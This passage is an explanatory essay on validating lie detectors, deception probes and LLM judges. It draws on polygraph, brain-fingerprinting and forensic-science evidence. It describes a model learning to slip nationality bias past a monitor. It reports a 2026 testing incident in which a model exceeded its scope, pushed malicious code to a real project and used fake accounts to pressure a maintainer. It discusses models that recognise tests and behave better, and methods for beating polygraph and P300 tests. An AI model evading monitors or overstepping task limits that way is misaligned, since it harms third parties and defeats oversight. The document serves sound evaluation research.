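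*Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) gives a more specific reason for suspicion. Innocent volunteers have no cause to worry about a theft that everybody knows is pretend, so a comparison question, such as whether they have ever hurt someone to get revenge, may well disturb them more. Their stronger reaction to the comparison question counts as a sign of innocence, but innocent suspects in a real investigation do have cause to worry about the accusation. Guilty volunteers also take the test straight after the "crime", while real suspects have often denied the accusation many times before they are tested, which can dull their reactions to it.

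### Confessions

Field studies avoid these problems by using the files of real investigations. Researchers then usually rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. But one of the main purposes of a polygraph examination is to get a confession from someone who fails, so the test helps produce the evidence that researchers later use to check it.

The National Research Council gives a hypothetical example of how studying only confessed cases can inflate a polygraph's measured true positive rate. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, so the true positive rate is 67 percent. Because both the police and the suspects believe the polygraph works, 30 percent of those who fail confess, but only 10 percent of those who pass do. The first group produces 60 confessions and the second produces 10. A researcher who studies only the suspects who confessed will find that 60 of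 70 failed and report a true positive rate of 86 percent.

More generally, let *s* be the real true positive rate, and suppose that guilty people are *r* times as likely to confess after failing as after passing. Then

apparent true positive rate = *rs* / ( *rs* + 1 − *s* ).

With *r* = 3, a real rate of 80 percent looks like 92 percent. A machine that failed half of all guilty suspects at random would seem to catch 75 percent of them. Even a useless machine could produce this result if suspects believed that it worked. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert box they believe is a polygraph.

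Iacono thinks the bias is even worse. An innocent person who fails does not normally confess, and a guilty person who passes has no reason to, so the examiner's mistakes never enter the study. Researchers then try to get an independent check by having a second examiner score the remaining charts without knowing the facts of the case. But examiners score charts very consistently, so the second will mostly repeat the first one's verdict, which was right in every case that got into the study.

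In 1991 Iacono and his colleague Patrick tried to avoid this problem in a study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph, and looked for confessions that came later, as the police kept investigating. The polygraph was right about only 57 percent of the suspects whom these confessions showed to be innocent. Iacono and Patrick could not calculate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police generally stopped investigating once somebody had failed the test.

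Some evidence suggests, however, that confessions do not always distort a sample. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, analysed 3,349 examinations from the US Army's criminal investigators. They found no significant difference in how well the polygraph detected guilty suspects who had confessed and guilty suspects whom investigators had caught in other ways. But neither group includes guilty people who passed the test and were never caught, and these are the errors that matter most.

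An AI lab can make the same mistake when it monitors its users. The monitor in the earlier example scans a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and catches 95. If staff read only the conversations it flags, they will find those 95 but none of the 5 it missed. Reading a random sample of the rest hardly helps, because 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain on average only 0.05 of the missed ones. A better method is to plant dangerous conversations in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches, although these would again be staged cases. The National Research Council's suggestions for the polygraph included a similar method, in which actors trained to lie or tell the truth are mixed in with real examinees.

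### Why medical tests get worse in general use

According to the National Research Council, medical tests seldom perform as well in general use as they did in their first evaluations. Developers usually first try a test on people who clearly have the disease and people who clearly don't, and have expert technicians run it with fresh materials. Doctors then use it on patients who have early or mild disease, or who have other illnesses or take medicines that interfere with the result. A probe could also perform worse in use if its developers test it on blatant requests for malware and harmless requests for recipes, then apply it to ambiguous questions about computer security.

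Another bias arises when researchers evaluate a medical test during ordinary care. A positive result may lead a doctor to investigate further and find the disease, while a patient with a negative result goes home undiagnosed. The test then seems more accurate than it is, much as the polygraph does when police concentrate on people who failed. Polygraph examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand. If they expect a suspect to be guilty, they may conduct the interview in a way that makes the suspect react.

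Laboratory and field studies of the polygraph therefore probably both overstate its accuracy, though for different reasons. This makes the similarity of their accuracy indexes weaker evidence that either is correct. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the overstatement. Similarly, the court in *Semrau* distinguished laboratory error rates from real ones, knowing that they might differ but not by how much.

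### Lies told on instruction

It can be unclear whether a language model had any intention to deceive, whereas for a person there is a fact about what they intended, even if only they know it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they need to validate a deception detector. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome.

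Much misleading behaviour falls short of this. A stick insect deceives birds without doing anything, and an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. But a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model probably resembles the opossum, because it has learned to respond to a cue and is not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

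A harder example comes from an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another decided on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal the bias, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but think it would take further investigation to find out. Until then, nobody can say whether a detector that flags these summaries is right.

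When researchers tell a model to play a deceptive character, the model may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be writing fiction as instructed. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts something it wrote in another conversation may be lying, or it may have accepted the prompt's premise and be answering honestly.

These doubts make it hard to interpret how probes perform on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did much worse on uninstructed lies than on instructed ones, while the probes in *Telling FIBS* still worked on models that lied about a hidden goal. But each result measures agreement with labels, so a poor score may mean either that the probe missed real deception or that the answers labeled deceptive weren't deceptive.

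Smith and colleagues consider several solutions. Researchers could try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could label examples by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. They could also change what a model is told about its audience and see whether its false statements change too. Suppose a dog has learned to whine at the door, as if it needed the toilet, because this gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when it can see that its owner doesn't believe it, it is probably acting from habit. Testing a model this way is slow for each example, but it produces meaningful labels.

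### Models that notice the test

Volunteers in a mock crime know they are in an experiment. Language models increasingly seem to recognise experiments too, and an incident in 2026 showed how much this complicates the evidence.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

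*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

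Newer Claude models attacked less often, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that they also more often wrote that they were being tested. Better training may have made the models less willing to attack, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about these explanations. In September 2026 Anthropic had described a similar improvement after replaying a separate incident, although the newer models still took harmful actions at rates it called concerning.

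A hypothetical example shows why the explanation matters. Suppose both the old and new versions of a model attack in 20 percent of the runs they take to be real and 2 percent of the runs they recognise as tests. The old version recognises 10 percent of runs as tests, and the new version recognises 80 percent. Attacks then fall from 18.2 to 5.6 percent of all runs, although the model's behaviour in each situation hasn't changed. If users give the new version only real tasks, and it takes them to be real, it will attack as often as the old version would.

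Sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test works only if such statements reliably show what the model is responding to. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The replays suggest that it may also call a setting simulated without good reason, perhaps as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in such a run deserves less trust, because the test may be the only reason for it.

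Staged scenarios are a doubtful source of labels for a deception probe. If the model takes the other people in a scenario to be simulated, it may not be trying to deceive anyone, and a probe trained on that example may fail on real deception. One partial check is to run the same scenario with more and fewer signs that it is artificial. If the probe's scores change while the model's behaviour stays the same, the probe is probably responding in part to the staging.

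### The Alternative Annotator Test

Many judgments that labs hand over to LLM judges, such as whether a summary is coherent or a reply is supportive, have no correct answer, and people differ about them. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed, therefore checks whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as the members of the group agree with each other.

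1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the excluded person's label matches them. With categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
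3. The researcher calculates two advantage probabilities. The model's is the share of items on which it matched the others at least as well as the excluded person did. The person's is the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both, so the two can add up to more than 100 percent.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's probability is higher than the person's probability minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
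5. The researcher repeats this for each person and tightens the significance thresholds, because several tests give chance more opportunities to produce a win.
6. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as one annotator on 80, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85. They must then have tied on 65 items, the model was better on 15, and the annotator was better on 20. The annotator's average lead is 0.05 per item. To see whether it is reliably below ε, the researcher calculates

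*t* = (0.05 − ε) / (*s* / √100),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, here about 0.59. With ε = 0.2, *t* is about −2.5. If the annotator's true lead were 0.2, a result this favourable to the model would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the model wins. The outcome depends heavily on the allowance:

| Allowance | Calderon and colleagues' use | *t* | *p*-value | Result with three annotators |
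|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.84 | 0.80 | Model loses |
| 0.1 | Crowd workers | −0.84 | 0.20 | Model loses |
| 0.15 | Skilled annotators | −1.69 | 0.047 | Model loses after correction |
| 0.2 | Experts | −2.53 | 0.007 | Model wins |

The model wins in the last row despite doing slightly worse than the annotator, because the test only requires it to be less than 20 points worse. This is reasonable if experts are scarce and the lab would otherwise have no labels. But it means a model can replace an expert with a performance too poor to replace a crowd worker. A lab that reports a pass should also report the allowance and explain why losing that much agreement is acceptable.

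Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbot conversations, and none passed on a set of news summaries until the prompt included four examples with human labels. These results are for the models of early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how many tasks a current model would pass.

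When models rated images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. On the same images, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators overall and GPT-4o beat none. So a lab can't assume that a judge that passes on one question will pass on a related one, or that another strong model will do as well.

### Thresholds for agreement

Other researchers set a fixed score that a judge has to reach. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI builds judges for news answers. They first check that experts who apply the same written standards agree with each other, and ask for at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement 1. The judge must then score above 0.70 on F1 when they compare it with the experts' settled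 labels. F1 combines precision (the positive predictive value) with recall (the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge for political neutrality scored 0.86, and the judge that sorted cited sources into six types scored 0.81. The experts' agreement with one another on the direction of political bias was 0.65, just below the bar. Goldfarb and colleagues still reported a score of 0.79 for the judge of bias direction and called the results promising. If a lab treats the first bar as a requirement, it should fix the standards before it interprets the judge's score.

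A threshold of 0.70 can also be easy to pass. If 60 percent of items are positive, a judge that labels everything positive has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. Averaging the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes solves this only if both count equally. When 90 percent of items are negative, a judge that always answers "negative" scores 0.85 on an average weighted by class size and 0.47 on an equal one. Goldfarb and colleagues' main figures are weighted by class size, but they also publish equal averages, which also pass.

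A judge that does well on individual labels may not do well on the judgment people care about. Forum AI combines the labels for all the sources in an answer into one score for the quality of its sourcing. The judge's combined scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. That correlation was higher than the 0.14 and 0.16 of two judges built without expert guidance, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two answers has better sources.

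A signal's measured agreement with experts also depends on the form of the question. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether AI systems had correctly revised the rules on who may join a clinical trial. Ten experts rated some of the same revisions. On a five-point scale (0 to 4), agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 among the experts themselves. On a yes/no question about whether the revision was acceptable, agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.29, with a large margin of uncertainty.

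Both figures are versions of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But the version for the five-point scale gives credit for near misses, so a difference of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. Ro and Abbasi-Asl argue that a yes/no answer loses information about partial agreement, and they made the scale their main measure because the judge agreed better with people on it. That choice is sensible for comparing average quality, but less reassuring for someone who has to accept or reject a particular revision.

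The judge rated 75 percent of GPT-4o's revisions as 3 or 4, meaning at least "largely equivalent" to the correct revision, but called only 20 percent acceptable when asked for a yes or no answer. The two measures also ranked the systems differently, with Llama 3.1 70B having the highest share of acceptable revisions but GPT-4o scoring higher on the scale. A lab should therefore measure agreement on the decision it plans to make, and choose the measure before seeing which one looks best.

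### When the people are wrong

All these methods treat agreement with people as success, so a judge that shares human mistakes looks better than one that avoids them. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for classification tasks, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer.

Suppose three annotators label 100 answers, and all three accept the same confident but false claims in 30 of them. A judge that makes the same 30 mistakes ties with every annotator on every item and passes. A judge that labels every answer correctly fails, because it ties on 70 items and loses on 30, which puts each annotator ahead by 0.3, more than even the most generous allowance.

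Calderon and colleagues note that someone could misuse the test by deliberately choosing weak annotators. Annotators who make the same mistakes are more of a danger than careless ones who make unrelated mistakes, because shared errors look like consensus. Unrelated mistakes make annotators disagree with each other, and this noise makes it harder for any model to pass.

Letting a judge abstain can secure agreement with people, but it does not ensure that the judgments are correct. In *Trust or Escalate*, a judge answers only when sufficiently confident, and otherwise passes the item to a stronger model or leaves it undecided. The method sets the confidence threshold from a sample of human preferences and guarantees, with high probability, a chosen rate of agreement with the human majority. With a target of 90 percent on a set of summaries, the system judged about 56 percent of the items. The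 guarantee assumes that new items resemble the sample.

Using experts helps to the extent that they know more than non-experts. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy where the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right, but experts who rate the neutrality of news answers rarely get comparable feedback, so high agreement among them may reflect shared training more than shared knowledge. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might set different standards.

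Some questions may have no right answer beyond the consensus. If a lab wants to know whether users will find a reply friendly, the users' opinion is the right answer. But many judgments mix taste with fact, such as when a grader rewards an answer for being both clear and correct. A lab can check the factual part separately by including items whose answers it knows from another source, including some that people commonly get wrong. If the judge agrees with the graders' wrong answers on those items, it has learned their mistakes.

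## Replication by independent groups

A signal can agree well with reliable ground truth by luck, through a programming error, or because of something peculiar to the study's participants. Researchers repeat studies to rule out these explanations, and different kinds of repetition rule out different ones.

Rerunning the same analysis on the same data catches calculation mistakes, but it can't reveal an unrepresentative sample because it uses the same sample. Repeating the study on enough new subjects can reveal that problem. The National Academies' manual for judges cites research that found that studies linking brain scans to differences between people need thousands of participants for their results to reproduce.

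Developers who repeat their own studies may carry the same bias into each one, because they want the test to succeed and have to decide which recordings are too noisy to use and which participants to exclude. Replication by independent groups with no stake in the result guards against this. Brain fingerprinting, for example, went a long time without it.

### Farwell's record

In a 2012 review, Lawrence Farwell reported that his version of the P300 test had made no errors in more than 200 cases. Meijer and colleagues checked the 13 studies in the review's tables and found that only two peer-reviewed articles supported them, with 30 participants in total. Their tests produced 48 correct decisions and 6 indeterminate ones. The other studies appeared in conference presentations and abstracts, which gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the studies.

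Some participants also appeared more than once. Farwell had tested four people on minor offences such as underage drinking, once on their own offence and once on somebody else's. The tables listed them as eight subjects in each of two studies.

Farwell and Richardson (2013), in *Brain fingerprinting*, reply that the tables counted tests rather than people, and that their critics, not they, added up the rows. They also cite four more studies, by then published in a journal, in which all 76 decisions were correct. It is reasonable to count two tests of one person separately, but the same eight tests should not be counted again because they are listed twice.

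With the newer studies, the peer-reviewed record came to 124 decisions without an error. At 95 percent confidence, this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4 percent. Farwell and Richardson describe their figure of "less than 1 percent" as a conservative way of reporting zero, but supporting that figure would take 299 independent decisions without an error.

Almost all of this work came from Farwell and his co-authors. *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren-Grace et al., 2022) identifies only one exception, a 1997 paper in which John Allen and William Iacono applied Farwell's algorithm to recordings from one of their own earlier experiments and found it very accurate. This was a useful check of the algorithm, but it did not test Farwell's equipment or how he chose the items.

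### Standards set by the inventor

Other researchers had used similar methods with much worse results. A 2004 study by Peter Rosenfeld's group, for example, had an error rate more than ten times as high as Farwell's. Farwell said this was because they had not followed his 20 scientific standards. The standards are instructions for running the test, such as having the person press one button for targets and using a mathematical algorithm to classify the responses. He predicted that studies that "substantially meet" them would have an error rate below 1 percent overall and below 5 percent in each study.

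Meijer and colleagues object that the standards are Farwell's personal views and that he applies them selectively. His 1991 study did not meet standards 4, 8 and 10, yet he counts it among the successes. Farwell and Richardson answer that those three standards may improve the results but are not necessary for a low error rate.

Farwell had a reasonable case for setting Rosenfeld's study aside, since by his count it met fewer than half of the standards. A failed test is weak evidence against a method if the researchers left out half its steps. But nobody had defined "substantially", and Farwell decided which standards were necessary after seeing the results. He could count a successful study that missed three standards as support for his hypothesis, along with a failed study that missed more, so almost any past result could be made to fit.

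Someone could still test the prediction by following all 20 standards and counting the errors, if both sides agreed beforehand that the study qualified. The same problem could arise when outsiders get poor results from an AI lab's probe and the lab replies that they used the wrong threshold or prompt. That reply is much more convincing if the lab published the correct settings before the outsiders began.

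### The New Zealand tests

A team at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand carried out such a test of brain fingerprinting. GeekWire calls it the second robust independent review of the technique in 30 years. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Farwell helped set up the experiments and trained the testers, but the team ran the final series without him. Because he had trained and certified the testers, he could not easily argue that they had used the wrong method.

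The team interviewed volunteers about a memorable event, such as a car accident. For each event they used, they prepared six probes, which only someone who had been there should recognise, along with six targets and 24 irrelevant items. They then tested the person who had described the event and others who knew nothing about it. The testers did not know who had described the event.

Farwell's software drew 1,000 random samples of each person's recorded responses. For each sample, it checked whether the average response to the probes was more like the response to the targets or to the irrelevant items. If the probes were closer to the targets in at least 90 percent of the samples, the software classified the person as knowing about the event. If they were closer in 30 percent or less, it classified the person as not knowing. It classified any result in between as indeterminate.

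Afzali and colleagues tested students in one study and men on parole in another, using crimes to which the men had confessed. In 2023, Afzali, Jones and colleagues, in *Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting*, reported a further study of students. The results of all three were:

| Study | Knew the event: detected | Did not know: cleared | Did not know: wrongly flagged | Indeterminate |
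|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2022) | 9 of 9 | 18 of 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Parolees (2022) | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Students (2023) | 15 of 16 | 14 of 15 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 26 of 27 | 38 of 44 | 3 | 4 |

These counts are clearer than the percentages in the papers. The 2022 paper gives an accuracy of 91.7 percent for the parolees, or 11 out of 12, which counts the three indeterminate results as correct. The test was right about 8 of the 12. The 2023 paper gives a false positive rate of 3.2 percent, which is one error among all 31 people tested. Only 15 of them could have been false positives, so the rate was 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent.

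Over the three studies, the software wrongly flagged 3 of the 44 people who knew nothing about the event. The 95 percent interval for this rate runs from about 1 to 19 percent. Farwell predicted that errors of all kinds would total less than 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of three or more errors in a sample of 71 would be less than 4 percent. The results are therefore strong evidence against his claim, but they show that the method usually works under these conditions.

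Repetition alone can mislead, because if a test responds to something unusual about a particular person, a second test may repeat the first mistake. This may have happened with one of the parolees. The software wrongly flagged him for a robbery of an armoured guard, then flagged him again when the team tested him on a second crime that he knew nothing about. When they tested him on his own crime, stealing a dog, the result was indeterminate. He had followed the instructions, and the team could not fully explain the errors, though they suspected poor recordings.

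The software reported high confidence in its wrong verdicts, with 93.5 and 90.1 percent for this man's two false positives and 95.3 and 98.5 percent for the two students it wrongly flagged. These figures measure how consistently the software reaches the same verdict when it resamples one person's recordings, not the probability that the verdict is right.

Three of the parolees and three students in the later study gave up on the test because they could not control their blinking. Farwell's studies had reported no such cases.

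Before the test, the team showed the list of probes to people who knew about an event, to confirm that they remembered the items. A police investigator could not do this with a suspect, and it probably made the probes easier to detect, so the 26 correct detections out of 27 may be too favourable. Showing the list is unlikely to explain the false positives, though, because the people who knew nothing about the event did not get it, and nobody told them which items were the probes.

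The team also leased its equipment from Farwell's company. The software did not show all its processing steps, and the team could not export the raw data. They could repeat the study on new people, but nobody else could rerun the analysis with different software to see whether poor recordings had caused the errors.

In *Brain fingerprinting field study on major, terrorist crimes* (2023), Farwell and a different Richardson reported 23 more tests without an error and stated that all published results from every laboratory fitted the standards hypothesis. The paper went online shortly before the first New Zealand results, and the claim is no longer true. The New Zealand team also points out that other P300 tests have reached similar accuracy without the 20 standards, so it is unclear which of the standards matter.

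### Foundational validity

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a general rule for how much testing a forensic method needs. Its report covered methods that compare samples, such as fingerprints, bullets and DNA. Under this rule, a method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate" at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means that one examiner gets the same result each time, and reproducible means that different examiners get the same result as each other.

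PCAST asks for tests by multiple groups, on a large number of samples similar to those in real cases. The studies must measure both the true positive and the false positive rate. PCAST separately requires validity as applied, meaning that the examiner must be able to use the method properly and must have done so in the case at hand.

If every step of a method is precisely defined, researchers can check the steps one at a time. If the result depends on an examiner's judgment, they have to treat the examiner as a black box, setting many problems with known answers and counting the mistakes. In one such study, the FBI gave 169 fingerprint examiners problems drawn from 744 pairs of prints. The FBI's research suggests an error rate of around one in several hundred, although a former head of its fingerprint unit had testified that the rate was one in 11 million.

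Some forensic organisations replied that experience, training and professional standards could also establish validity. PCAST (2017) answered in an addendum that these help people use a valid method well, but that only testing can show the method is valid. The Justice Department had said that PCAST overlooked many suitable studies. When PCAST asked for them, the department eventually replied that it had none to add.

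The addendum also says that a method should have at least two properly designed studies. PCAST found only one for matching ammunition to a particular gun. In some of the many older studies, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options, so examiners could work by elimination. These studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive results by a factor of more than 100. Several studies with the same flaw can agree and all be wrong. Deception probes face a similar risk if every group tests them on lies that a model was instructed to tell.

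Another dispute concerned software that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. In a New York murder case, programs from two competing firms gave different results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. One developer, John Buckleton, agreed that such programs need testing on different kinds of mixture. The other, Mark Perlin, argued that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his program to implicate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed because the mathematics depends on assumptions about DNA samples that could be false.

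Fingerprint specialists made the more practical objection that black-box studies could use up the money needed to understand how examiners reach their decisions. PCAST accepted that more black-box studies would add little once a method had passed some good ones. But it thought a method without any should not be used in court until it had them.

Brain fingerprinting does not yet meet PCAST's standard. All three New Zealand studies came from one group. They included only two people with knowledge of a real crime, and the test items came from the participants' own accounts rather than from a crime scene.

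### Repeating AI results

An LLM judge is automated, but nobody can check its reasoning step by step, so it needs the kind of black-box testing that PCAST recommends for human examiners. A simple activation probe is a borderline case because anyone with the weights can check the arithmetic, but checking it does not show that the score reflects deception.

Rerunning an analysis should be easier in AI than in brain research. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that researchers can reproduce an open model's activations exactly under the right numerical settings. Outsiders studying a closed model are in much the same position as the New Zealand team. They may see a probe's outputs, but they can't recompute them without the activations. For example, researchers could try Google DeepMind's probe designs on an open model, but that would not reveal the probes' error rates on Gemini.

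Von Klinski and colleagues found serious faults in most of the earlier probes they examined, which shows why it is worth having other people repeat the work. But they also built a competing probe, which did very well on their tests, so they were not entirely disinterested. Rosenfeld likewise had his own P300 method when he criticised Farwell's. Competitors are useful for finding faults in a signal, but someone else should check the replacements they propose.

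Access matters for evaluations of a model's behaviour too. The UK AI Security Institute could replay its July 2026 incident with newer Claude models, so it could question whether their behaviour had improved or they had recognised the test. If only Anthropic had been able to run the models, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's interpretation. An outside group needs to know which version it is testing and be free to publish an unfavourable result.

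Even an otherwise exact repetition can fail if the judge has changed. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini rated more than twice as many answers misaligned as GPT-4o mini did when both judged the same set. A lab that switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini between two evaluations could conclude that its model had started giving misaligned answers twice as often, when the model had not changed.

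### How long a validation lasts

An old study of brain fingerprinting can still be informative, because the P300 response of a person tested today is presumably much like that of a person tested in 1991. An AI lab, however, may replace both the judge and the model being judged within a few months. If it replaces the judge every four months and the model every three, it will use six different pairings over a year, for an average of two months each. Journals are far too slow to publish a replication in that time, since the first New Zealand paper took nearly ten months from submission to acceptance.

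If only the judge changes, the lab doesn't have to start again. It can run the old and new judges on the same answers and look at where they disagree. With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one of them is right about each disputed answer. If *d* is the share of answers on which they disagree, and *e* is a judge's overall error rate, then

|*e*(new) − *e*(old)| ≤ *d*.

Suppose the old judge has an error rate of 8 percent, and the old and new judges disagree on 300 of 10,000 answers. The new judge's error rate must be between 5 and 11 percent. People need to grade only the 300 disputed answers to find out where in that range it lies. If the new judge is right about 200 of them and the old one about 100, the new judge makes 100 fewer mistakes, so its error rate is 7 percent.

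This shortcut is less useful for monitoring rare events, where a small rise in the false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If that rate has to stay below 1 in 10,500, a disagreement on 3 percent of conversations is far too large to ignore. The lab also has to measure false positives and false negatives separately, because a judge can make fewer mistakes overall while wrongly flagging more harmless conversations.

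When the model being judged changes, the old human grades no longer help much, because the new model gives different answers and may make different mistakes. In Fiedler's biology test, the same judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better for Qwen than for Gemma. The lab therefore needs people to grade a fresh sample of the new model's answers.

Keeping the old judge makes scores easier to compare over time but doesn't solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges tend to underrate models more accurate than themselves, so an unchanged judge may increasingly underrate newer models.

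Validation of a procedure for building judges or probes may last longer. Following PCAST's distinction, success on many models by several groups would be evidence that the procedure is sound in general, and a smaller test on each new version would show whether it had worked that time. The smaller test remains necessary for a long time, because a procedure that has worked for five models in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 percent, even if those models are a fair sample of future ones.

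## Accuracy against people who try to beat the test

Most studies of lie tests use volunteers who cooperate, but a guilty suspect has good reason not to. A countermeasure is anything a tested person does to change the result. A test's robustness is its accuracy when the people tested know how it works and want to defeat it. Ordinary accuracy predicts robustness poorly. One fMRI test was right about every participant when they didn't use countermeasures, but about only a third of them when they did.

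### Polygraph countermeasures

The National Research Council's accuracy figures for the polygraph apply only to people with no training in countermeasures. Training could matter a great deal, because people can deliberately alter every bodily response the machine records. For example, someone lying about a burglary can appear truthful by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions, even if they don't stay calm when asked about the burglary.

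The psychologist Charles Honts and his colleagues found in a series of laboratory studies that very short training in how to beat a polygraph test made liars much less likely to fail it. Physical countermeasures generally worked better than mental ones. The National Research Council treated these results with caution because the crimes were pretend and most of the evidence for a large effect came from Honts's group. It concluded that some countermeasures apparently can let a liar pass under some laboratory conditions. It added that if well-resourced spies could use countermeasures effectively, this could "seriously undermine any value of polygraph security screening".

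The committee could not establish whether such spies would succeed. It found no studies of highly motivated people with extensive training, and it did not know whether a liar could fool an examiner trained to look for signs of countermeasures. Examiners often say they can spot countermeasures. An early study by Honts's group supported that claim, but the group's later studies found that examiners were bad at it, and there was no evidence that they could detect mental countermeasures. The committee thought classified research might exist, but the National Research Council had no access to any and could not confirm its existence.

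Even a perfect detector of countermeasures would not solve the screening problem, because innocent people use them too. *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) cites a laboratory study by Honts's group in which 46 percent of innocent volunteers and 68 percent of guilty ones reported trying countermeasures. Suppose that among 10,000 employees, all 10 spies use countermeasures but only 5 percent of the loyal employees do. A perfect detector would then flag about 510 people, of whom 2 percent are spies. Several agencies told the National Research Council that they may treat someone caught using countermeasures like someone who failed the test. There is also evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive.

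### Countermeasures against the P300 test

People can prepare countermeasures to a brain-wave test before an item appears. Rosenfeld's team taught volunteers to give the irrelevant items a private meaning, so that the probe would no longer stand out. Some researchers had expected brain waves to be much harder to manipulate. David Lykken, who invented the concealed information test, argued in 1998 that countermeasures were unlikely to work against a signal that appears within a few hundred milliseconds.

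The first experiment had 33 students in three groups of 11. Two groups carried out a mock crime, and one of these also learned the countermeasure. The third group was innocent. In the second experiment, a class of advanced students tried to conceal their own birthdays in three weekly sessions. They knew nothing about countermeasures in the first week, used one in the second, and were told not to use it in the third.

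The team scored the recordings in two ways. One score was based on whether the probe produced a larger response than the irrelevant items. The other, as in Farwell and Donchin's 1991 protocol, was based on how closely the response to the probe resembled the response to the target.

| Guilty participants | Caught by size of response | Caught by resemblance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no countermeasure | 9 of 11 (82%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
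| Experiment 1, countermeasure | 2 of 11 (18%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Experiment 2, week 1, no countermeasure | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Experiment 2, week 2, countermeasure | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Experiment 2, week 3, told not to use it | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The groups were small, but the drop from 82 to 18 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.08, which looks like a misprint, because the stated test gives about 0.009 for these counts.

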